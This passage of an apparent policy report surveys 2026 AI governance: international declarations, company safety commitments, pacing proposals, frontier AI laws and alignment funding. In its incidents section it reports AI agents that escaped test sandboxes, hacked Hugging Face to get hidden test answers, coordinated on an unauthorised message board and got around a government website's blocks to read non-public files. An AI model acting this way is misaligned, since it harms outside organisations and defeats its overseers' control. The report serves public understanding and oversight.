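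Suppose a Chinese company's AI agents escape from a test and begin breaking into American hospitals' computers. Beijing could call Washington quickly to help the hospitals defend themselves and to explain that the attack was an accident. But the call would also reveal what the company's model can do and how badly the company had secured it, so Chinese officials might prefer to wait and hope that nobody traces the attack. If the two governments haven't agreed on which incidents must be reported, those officials could later claim that this one was too small.

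States have addressed a similar problem before. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to tell others when and where a nuclear accident happened if the radiation could cross its borders. Countries can measure radiation arriving from abroad, so a government that hides an accident risks being caught. A break-in by AI agents may be much harder to trace, so a channel for reporting AI incidents would depend more on trust.

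There is no public confirmation that the November round took place. It was still due on 17 November. A week later, Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) discussed what the two sides should take up next, and its photo caption still described the dialogue as set for November. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a meeting or a result. Officials may have met privately, or they may not have met at all.

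When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, they did agree that people must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Neither side explained how this would work. The understanding extends a 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It concerns which decisions armies hand over to machines, and an army could keep all of those decisions in human hands while companies in the same country built systems that nobody could control.

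Both countries also belong to APEC, the group of Pacific economies that met in Shenzhen. Chen Xu, the Chinese official who chaired its preparatory meetings, said members had reached consensus on using AI safely (Stan, 2026, *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says*). As host, China had good reason to announce consensus, and safe use is a much looser goal than control of frontier models.

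### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security. They reaffirmed a "shared interest and common responsibility" in building advanced AI that is safe, secure, useful and widely available. The declaration is the closest diplomatic text to the UK government's sentence of July 2025, though the responsibility is for building safe AI, not for expanding a field of research.

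Two official versions of the Paris declaration on AI safety and security list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies and four civil-society organisations, including Bengio's LawZero and the ratings group SaferAI. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine states. The declaration stayed open to others, so these three governments probably signed after Canada compiled its list.

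The Dutch version lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Japanese company Sakana AI appears only on the Canadian list. The Dutch page lists no civil-society signatories, though the government may simply have chosen not to include them. The Dutch version also adds "verification" to the results it describes as urgent.

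Neither list includes the United States, China, India, Germany or the European Commission. Google, Meta, Amazon and all Chinese companies are also missing. Only five of the 20 countries that launched the Call for Control in September appear, although the new declaration cites the call with approval. An absence does not prove a refusal, because some of the missing governments may sign later and nobody has published a list of those invited.

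Britain signed the new text after refusing the Paris statement of February 2025 as too vague about governance and security. The new text covers both in much more detail. Three days later, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Britain and Norway promised to work more closely on AI security and international governance.

The signatories "commit" to some actions but only "recognize" that others would be valuable, so what they have to do depends largely on the verb.

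| Who | What they undertook | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Establish a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks | No deadline or budget |
| Everyone | Publish test results in a standard format and create a public repository for them | Only "non-sensitive" results |
| Everyone | Ensure strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | No duty on governments to set any |
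| Everyone | Share information on serious incidents | They recognise its value and will explore whether a new mechanism would help |
| Governments | Offer confidential channels for whistleblowers | No deadline |
| Governments | Make legal responsibility for large-scale damage clear | They recognise the need, without promising a law |
| Developers | Disclose what models can do, their limitations and their known risks | No date or format |
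| Developers | Support testing by independent evaluators | Where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Developers | Build ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use | Only for operations within their control |

The promise to build shutdown mechanisms relates most directly to loss of control. It covers unreleased models that a company is still training or using internally. An independent engineer could check whether such a mechanism exists and test it, but the declaration doesn't assign anyone to do this. A very capable system might resist being shut down, so a shutdown mechanism can't replace alignment.

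The promise to follow national safety standards requires little where a national authority has set few standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American companies, and the United States did not sign. Unless they accept other countries' standards for their work in the United States, the promise adds little to what American law already requires of them.

The signatories accept that responsibility should depend on each actor's role. This is a form of differentiated responsibility, but it omits the part of the Rio Declaration's principle under which richer countries owe more because they have more money and technology. Sierra Leone and France signed the same text, which does not require France to pay for Sierra Leone's share of the work. It includes only an aim to make testing methods and results more accessible to countries in different regions.

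The declaration treats misalignment and loss of control as risks that the common testing framework should address. It does not commit governments to funding research on preventing them, so a government could comply fully without contributing to the Alignment Project or any similar fund.

### What a signature can show

Dozens of governments could endorse "trustworthy AI" in New Delhi because each could decide for itself what the phrase meant. One might have meant chatbots that don't criticise the president, and another might have meant hospital software that doesn't make mistakes.

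A signature is better evidence that a government agrees about a risk when the text names a particular danger. Of the main multilateral statements that do, China has joined one, at Bletchley, and the United States has joined two, at Bletchley and Seoul, both before Trump returned to office. The two countries' incident channel is more recent evidence that both take some AI risks seriously, though neither has published what counts as an incident. Refusals are harder to interpret. Kratsios objected to global governance but did not deny that people could lose control of AI, so his refusal is clearer evidence of disagreement about the remedy than about the danger.

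A text shows agreement on duties only if it commits governments to something they might otherwise not do and gives other governments a way to respond if one fails. The Montreal Protocol did this with fixed cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals and trade restrictions. No AI text since 2023 has anything similar, and fewer countries tend to sign when the wording comes closer to a duty.

The Paris Declaration at least includes promises that outsiders can check. By the end of 2027, it should be clear whether its signatories have created the public repository and whether each government has opened a channel for whistleblowers. Keeping these promises, with no penalty for breaking them, would be better evidence of a shared responsibility than the declaration itself. If governments did neither, the other signatories could complain, but the text gives them no way to do more.

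## What AI companies have promised and done

Governments can request or legally require safer AI, but only the companies that build frontier AI can change how they train a model or hold it back when something looks wrong. The companies' promises are also more specific than the ones governments have made to each other, so it is easier to tell whether the companies have kept theirs.

### The Seoul commitments

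At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy, describes three outcomes the companies should achieve: managing the risks of their models, being accountable for doing so, and letting outsiders see how they do it.

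The most concrete promise was to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework explains which dangers a company tests for, how much risk it considers intolerable, and what it will do if a model approaches that level. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the level they had set. Keeping that promise could cost a company billions, but each company sets its own level and could set it so high that it never has to stop developing or deploying a model.

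As the deadline passed, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, reported that signatories had fallen short of their commitments. In a press release carried by Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), the group warned against letting companies benefit from the reputation that safety promises bring if they don't follow through. Four more companies later joined the commitments, bringing the total to twenty. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the research group METR, counts only twelve companies with a published framework, so at least eight signatories had not published one.

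The existing frameworks are often weak. Researchers scored the twelve on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%. The scores are low partly because of the comparison, since aviation has had a century to learn how aircraft fail. But the researchers scored only the companies' written plans, and a good plan is much easier to write than to carry out.

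The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, reached a similar conclusion in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). It found that the major American companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who makes the decision. A framework without a numerical threshold might require action when a model gives "significant" help to someone making a biological weapon, and two employees could then disagree about whether the same test result required the company to act.

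In 2023, leading companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored sixteen companies against a detailed rubric, based on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model.

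A company that protected its weights well but did not disclose how would also have scored zero, so the study measures openness more than safety. OpenAI had the highest score in 2025, but its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is about AI in general, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed in Seoul, did not sign the accord.

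All six companies signed the same two pages. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up when they train and deploy frontier models:

1. Controls that monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and that keep models from hacking into other systems.
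2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Nvidia mainly sells the chips others use to train their models, so it has less to do under the four layers than the other companies.

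Trump signed a text that names alignment, though only as something to monitor, within days of telling the United Nations that he rejected global control of AI. He seems willing to treat misaligned models as a problem for American companies to manage.

A company could follow the accord and still fail to detect a model that behaves well only during tests. The four layers do not require companies to pay for research on better monitoring, publish their own results or delay a model.

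The companies are also responsible for enforcing the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and talked of naming about ten people to oversee it, but it had no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Each company chooses its own auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board. Listed companies choose their financial auditors in much the same way, but those auditors need a licence and investors can sue them for negligence.

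Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. They quote Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who doubts that self-policing deserves so much faith after the summer's hacking incidents. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

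Mark Zuckerberg of Meta defended the accord as a start. The accord leaves room to turn the four layers into law later, which would be easier once companies had auditors and board committees in place. But Trump opposes federal AI legislation, so this is unlikely to happen soon.

### Proposals for slowing down

The accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI, although many of their own employees had asked for a way to do that. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories worried that AI would soon take over much of AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them.

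The employees wanted governments and companies to have the option of slowing down, though they did not ask anyone to do so yet. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race predicts this pressure, and here people in the race described it themselves. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, who have a great deal of influence over the pace of AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing mechanisms for slowing down before the government gets involved.

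In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face incident had shown what misaligned agents could do together. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that an extra year or two would be useful now that models are worth studying.

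His plan gives companies and states different jobs:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could check how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Some banks already have government supervisors working alongside their staff.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, since some of this coordination is legally difficult. Competition law, for instance, generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.
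- The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, and would need ways to verify them.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the part a company can do alone. In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the evaluators had started work, and outlined a law that would make every frontier company do more. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also let the government block risky training, and would require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. He still opposes a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states would use it to get ahead.

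Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf also points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A limit on everyone's speed could help whoever is ahead, which is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to set it. Amodei partly accepts this in his November plan, which gives the government power over training.

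On 21 September, OpenAI called for the United States to lead an international coalition on AI standards (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). The US government might accept such a coalition more readily than a UN body, but China would have little reason to adopt standards written by its main rival. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also been planning their own joint body, which could move faster than a coalition of states but would have no authority over companies that didn't join.

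On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

Such limits need a measure of ability, and the suggested one is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's uncertainty about what comes next is, on average, equivalent to a choice between four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity takes little computation to measure, and a company can measure it before it has trained the model to do anything dangerous.

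Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also argued that limiting it could push companies toward reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A company could stop improving its model's predictions just short of the limit, then use reinforcement learning to make the model far better at hacking, which might hardly change its perplexity.

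### Anthropic's draft bill

In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

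The court requirement would protect companies from officials who block a model for political reasons, a fair worry for a company that was fighting the Pentagon in court. But it puts the burden of proof on the government, which knows less about the model than its developer. By the time officials can prove that a catastrophe is imminent, it may be too late to prevent it. Amodei's November outline sounds tougher, but the text of a revised bill would be better evidence of what Anthropic would accept than either of his essays.

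### How companies have behaved

Sharing alignment results is the easiest item on this list for a company, and companies do a fair amount of it. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for signs of misalignment and published what they found, including unflattering results. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents in which their models broke out of tests and into real systems. The Future of Life Institute praises Anthropic for publishing the instructions its models run on and a description of how it wants them to behave.

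Amodei says that competition can encourage this kind of openness. When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but he is describing his own company's success and gives no figures. It would also work only for practices that job candidates can see, and nobody outside a company knows which results it has decided not to publish.

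Companies give outsiders much less access than they give their own staff. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are the main exception. Amodei writes that the White House accord advocated similar steps across the industry, but an auditor could assess a company's controls with far less access than an employee has.

OpenAI let outside groups analyse the Hugging Face incident, but only after the damage was done. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored its staff's security concerns months earlier. An evaluator working inside the company might have heard those concerns too, and could have reported them to someone other than the executives.

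Governments also get access to frontier models mainly when companies agree to it. In August 2026 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and others to review a framework for vetting these models before release. According to Fortune (2026), taking part is voluntary, and the White House planned to share the details only with companies that might participate. The public therefore can't tell what would make a model fail the vetting. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy with this secrecy.

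Relative to their means, companies have done least to fund independent research. OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project is the clearest example of a company giving cash for alignment work it does not control. OpenAI spent about that much every two hours in 2025. An external audit under the White House accord would also cost money, but it would examine one company's controls and might not produce a method others could use.

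The hardest test of a company's promises is slowing down alone, since a rival may take its customers. On 28 September, the day before the White House meeting, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Altman said that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model", according to Rugaber and colleagues. No law or agreement forced OpenAI to halt, but the decision may have served its own interests as well as everyone else's, because another incident like the one in July could have harmed it more than a delay. The length of a halt also matters, since many products ship a few weeks late for ordinary reasons.

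Early versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with weaker ones in February 2026. Anthropic argued that it would achieve little by stopping alone if less careful developers carried on. The Future of Life Institute has urged Anthropic to reverse changes in version 3.0.

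The argument may well be right about the consequences, but it means Anthropic's promise to stop depended on what its rivals did. Seven months later Amodei was calling for the whole industry to slow down. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or parts of its lead for its mission, but outsiders cannot check how much.

### Chinese developers

Most Chinese developers have not joined the agreements above. Zhipu AI signed in Seoul, but none of the twelve companies in METR's count is Chinese. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had made promises to the White House, so their results don't cover Chinese firms.

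In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of AI safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China, an industry body with government backing. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses, be more open about their safety measures and study the safety of advanced systems. Much of the Chinese text resembles the Western commitments, but it is less specific than the Seoul text about what would make a company hold a model back.

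The most detailed Chinese framework for managing frontier risks, including loss of control, comes from a research institute instead of a company. The Shanghai AI Laboratory published it in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. It sets "red lines" that no system should cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning.

Such thresholds are especially important for the many Chinese companies that publish their models for anyone to download. These companies can't halt a rollout the way OpenAI did in September, so they have to find any problems before release.

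### What the law requires

Since 2025, laws have turned some of these voluntary promises into duties. The main laws for frontier developers come from California, New York and the European Union.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers, with most duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
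| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation |
| The EU's AI Act, with rules for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for the most capable models | Test models; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure models against attack | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

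SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so breaking a promise in one can now be illegal. However, each company still writes its own framework and can weaken a promise by publishing a new version and explaining the change. A $1 million fine is also small for companies this large. Anthropic spent that much on research and development about every half hour in the first half of 2026.

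Lawsuits may worry companies more than fines. A class action over the Hugging Face incident accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-fraud law, and Duball reports that the plaintiffs reject the agents' autonomy as a defence. If they win, companies will have a strong financial reason to keep their agents under control, whether or not they have promised to.

None of the three laws requires alignment research. SB 53 touches on alignment by requiring a developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. Developers must also report certain cases in which a model deceives them to get around safeguards. These reports could help researchers, but a company can comply without funding any research.

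The AI Act does more to encourage alignment research, because developers of the most capable models have to reduce serious risks as well as report them. A company whose model might escape human control could meet that duty by improving the model's alignment, restricting what it can do, or not releasing it in Europe. If restrictions stop working as models become more capable, the company will have to either give up the European market or use better alignment methods, which it can still wait for someone else to discover.

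A legislature could instead require developers to spend a fixed share of their budgets on alignment. It would then have to decide what counts as alignment research, and companies would be tempted to relabel ordinary product work to meet the requirement. A levy that paid for independent research would avoid this problem, but none of the three laws includes one.

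## Why governments, companies and funders join forces

No law requires governments, companies and foundations to fund alignment research together, so those that do must have their own reasons. They may fear the risks of AI or need something a partner has. They may also hope that people will use AI more if they trust it, want an advantage for their own country or company, or want a say in future rules.

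A partner's reason for joining affects how long it is likely to stay. A company that funds alignment to reassure customers can stop once they are no longer worried, while one that fears losing control of its own models has more reason to keep paying as the models get stronger.

| Explanation | Who would join | When | What they would fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of the risk | Anyone exposed to it, including countries and foundations with no AI to sell | After alarming incidents or research results | Neglected work, such as finding hidden objectives |
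| Need for resources | Partners that have different things to offer | When one of them runs short, for instance of access to models | Projects that no partner could do alone |
| Wider adoption | Companies that sell AI and governments that want people to use it | When distrust slows sales | Reliability, and tests the public can see |
| National or commercial advantage | Allies and domestic companies, without their rivals | When a rival seems to be gaining | Researchers at home |
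| Influence over rules | Companies that expect regulation and governments that want to write it | When new rules look likely | Standards, tests and policy work |

Some of these predictions overlap. For example, a fund that paid for a standard test of deception would fit at least three of the explanations.

### What the partners say

When the UK government launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, it argued that a lack of trust was "one of the largest barriers to AI adoption", and that solving alignment would remove it and maintain Britain's "competitive edge". Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, cited growth, better public services and skilled jobs as well as national security. When OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, the government quoted Kanishka Narayan as saying that people had to trust AI before anyone could unlock its full power, and that this was "the mission driving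 all of us".

In the same two press releases, four partners gave reasons that did not include adoption or economic growth. Geoffrey Irving of AISI called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it was urgent to understand increasingly intelligent systems better. Mia Glaese of OpenAI said that alignment has to keep pace as systems become more capable and autonomous. Mark Greaves of Schmidt Sciences described alignment as a great scientific challenge.

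Other partners sounded more like the British ministers. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, spoke of his country's economic future. Nora Ammann of ARIA expected alignment problems to "define the next decade of AI adoption". John Davies of Amazon Web Services, which earns more when more customers run AI on its computers, wanted innovation "with trust at the forefront".

People's roles seem to explain these differences better than their sectors do, since Irving and Narayan worked for the same government. A minister has to persuade voters that the money will bring jobs, while a scientist has to persuade other scientists that the problem deserves their time. Talking about danger can also help a company by making its products sound powerful and its managers responsible. The statements are therefore weak evidence of motive, and the partners' spending is better evidence.

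The Alignment Project does not seem to choose its grants mainly to promote AI adoption. Good advertising can make people trust a model that deceives them, so a funder who cared most about adoption would prefer research that was likely to reassure the public. The fund instead pays for work such as the Tübingen team's, which could make every company's test results less reassuring.

### The exchange between AISI and Google DeepMind

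Governments, companies and funders work together because no sector has all the models, legal authority, expertise and fast funding that alignment work requires. Fear of the risk doesn't explain their cooperation, since each could fund research alone. Staff are also scarce, and governments recruit many of theirs from companies. The AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

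DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) gives AISI priority technical access to frontier models from Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab. The lab will also share signs that AI progress is speeding up and what it learns about economic effects and new security risks.

The same document covers public services and science. Google DeepMind and Google Cloud will explore a version of Gemini, Google's AI model, for government departments, and the lab will try to build another version around England's national curriculum. British scientists get priority access to its models for research. The agreement therefore serves security, adoption and economic growth, and each side can emphasise whichever aim it prefers.

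Google DeepMind's agreement with the UK government lasts 36 months, isn't legally binding and involves no money. It also rules out any advantage for the company when the government buys technology. That is a sensible protection, but a company whose engineers have spent three years helping departments will understand their needs better than its competitors do. The lab's leaders hope to repeat the arrangement elsewhere, and offer it as "a blueprint for other countries" in *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security* (Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025).

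AISI and the lab also made a separate agreement on research. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, list three subjects:

- Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read it for signs of a plan to cheat. This is called chain-of-thought monitoring.
- A model can follow instructions correctly and still harm its user's wellbeing. A companion chatbot might do everything a lonely person asks and leave that person lonelier.
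- Simulations of real work could help predict how AI will affect jobs.

The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists only reasoning and jobs as initial subjects, leaving out wellbeing. The institute's focus on security doesn't seem to explain the omission, because employment isn't a security subject either. The institute may have meant to start with two subjects.

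AISI gets access to models that it has no legal power to demand, while Google DeepMind gets testers with the standing of a government body and officials who will listen to it. Both sides depend on goodwill, which gives AISI a reason to be careful about what it publishes. After a damning report on Gemini, Google DeepMind could share less with AISI the following year without breaking any contract.

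Google DeepMind does not back the Alignment Project. It may have seen no need to pay for a relationship it already had with the British government, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic and OpenAI also signed agreements with the government in 2025 and they do support the fund.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit known software weaknesses, and had loosened their usual safeguards to see their full abilities. The AI agents escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the test's hidden answers. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the known damage was limited to several credentials and some internal datasets. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the UN's scientific panel found that the agents had coordinated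 on an unauthorised message board.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the system hadn't gone rogue, because it did what OpenAI asked and cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair, because hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the task. They disagree mostly about the word "rogue". OpenAI wanted to measure skill, but its agents pursued the score, a good example of goal misspecification.

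OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* came out on 26 August 2026, together with a report by METR. One problem OpenAI discusses is that it gave agents difficult tasks with no safe way to stop.

A few weeks before the Hugging Face incident, another OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website. The site repeatedly blocked the agent while it was gathering information about public spending on medicines, but it got around the blocks, read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) dates this to 18 June, though ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives 18 July. The government does not think the agent reached any personal information. OpenAI first told Australia on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox, and Anthony Albanese,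 the prime minister, complained about the delay and the method.

Anthropic searched its own records and found four similar cases, in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems although testers had told them they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the cases, so the company widened the search to 481 million. It found nothing else as serious.

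In a separate incident, AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise it was running. In 9 of 43 attempts, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI has since stopped giving models internet access by default in such tests. Since a government body ran this test, the case suggests that governments can contribute to the danger as well as contain it.

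Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models, which reason their way to convenient conclusions and are willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Better alignment methods would help with both. If fear of the risk drives coalitions, the summer of 2026 should have brought new members and more money for alignment research.

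### What followed

| Date | Event | Already planned before July 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2025 | Britain launches the Alignment Project | Yes |
| December 2025 | Britain's agreement with Google DeepMind | Yes |
| February 2026 | OpenAI and Microsoft join the fund | Yes |
| 25 May 2026 | Britain and Australia announce an agreement on AI safety and security | Yes |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face; Anthropic discloses three intrusions on 30 July | Incidents |
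| 4 August 2026 | AISI reports the incident in its own testing | Incident |
| 9 September 2026 | Anthropic discloses a fourth intrusion | Incident |
| 21 September 2026 | Leaders launch the Call for Control | Unknown |
| 23 September 2026 | UN Security Council meets on frontier AI; Australia reveals its breach | France's turn to lead the Council was fixed in advance |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | Unknown |
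| 13 October 2026 | Britain and Canada renew their AI partnership | The partnership already existed |
| 24 October 2026 | Britain announces an AI Biosecurity Lab | Unknown |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Declaration | Unknown |
| 30 November 2026 | Britain proposes a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 | Britain's G20 presidency was, but it made AI the priority in September |

All of the Alignment Project's known backers joined before these incidents became public, so the incidents can't explain why they joined, though fear of future incidents could. The fund did not grow after the incidents became public, and by August AISI had stopped telling researchers to expect a second round.

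Most new British money went to defence against particular threats. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) promises up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments, about eleven times the Alignment Project's total. The government's share is about €115 million (roughly £100 million), according to 24matins' *OpenAI, Anthropic et DeepMind rejoignent l’effort britannique pour la biosécurité* (2026), and the commitments may not all be cash. The lab will work on detecting biological threats and on vaccines and treatments, with support from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the biotechnology company Basecamp Research.

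This spending shows that governments and companies can find a lot of money for a danger they take seriously. Money for vaccines is easier to find because people already understand disease and a vaccine can be profitable. Philanthropy may have reacted differently. Coefficient Giving made unusually large AI safety commitments in August, the month after the Hugging Face incident, though it may have decided on those grants for other reasons.

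Australia is the clearest case of a country directly affected by an incident, but the breach seems to have affected its domestic rules more than its choice of international partners. It already backed the Alignment Project, and the Australian Government (2026) had agreed in May to share information and do joint research with Britain. Albanese learned of the breach the weekend before the Call for Control, which Australia signed, but governments usually settle such texts well before they announce them. He then set up a taskforce that includes Australia's AI Safety Institute, and said the taskforce's findings would inform a law on AI standards that his government was already developing.

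Britain and Canada renewed their partnership three weeks after Australia's announcement. The Cabinet Office said they would explore exchanging staff and coordinate some of their evaluations. They may have been responding to the summer's events, or the two institutes may have been updating an old agreement.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, gave a fuller account of his reasons on 30 November, when he told a parliamentary committee that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had written to him the day before. AISI's directors, who wrote the letter (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), warned that AI could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, though they remained highly uncertain (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). They also told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations"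 and that nobody can reliably show they will work on stronger systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

Burnham also cited a rise in cyberattacks. Britain's cybersecurity centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He said the benefits department had probably been attacked the week before. So fear clearly played a part, but new attacks and faster AI progress caused at least as much of it as the summer's incidents did.

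Britain's Prime Minister wants G20 countries to agree that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers report risks, that independent experts check their work, and that AI serves the public good. The first of these is close to a definition of alignment. Yet the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) mentions no new international fund for alignment research. The Budget committed another £500 million to testing frontier AI, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. AISI will publish details of proposed international standards and offer its expertise to other countries. That would help countries that can't test frontier models themselves and give Britain a large say in how they test.

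### The charge of regulatory capture

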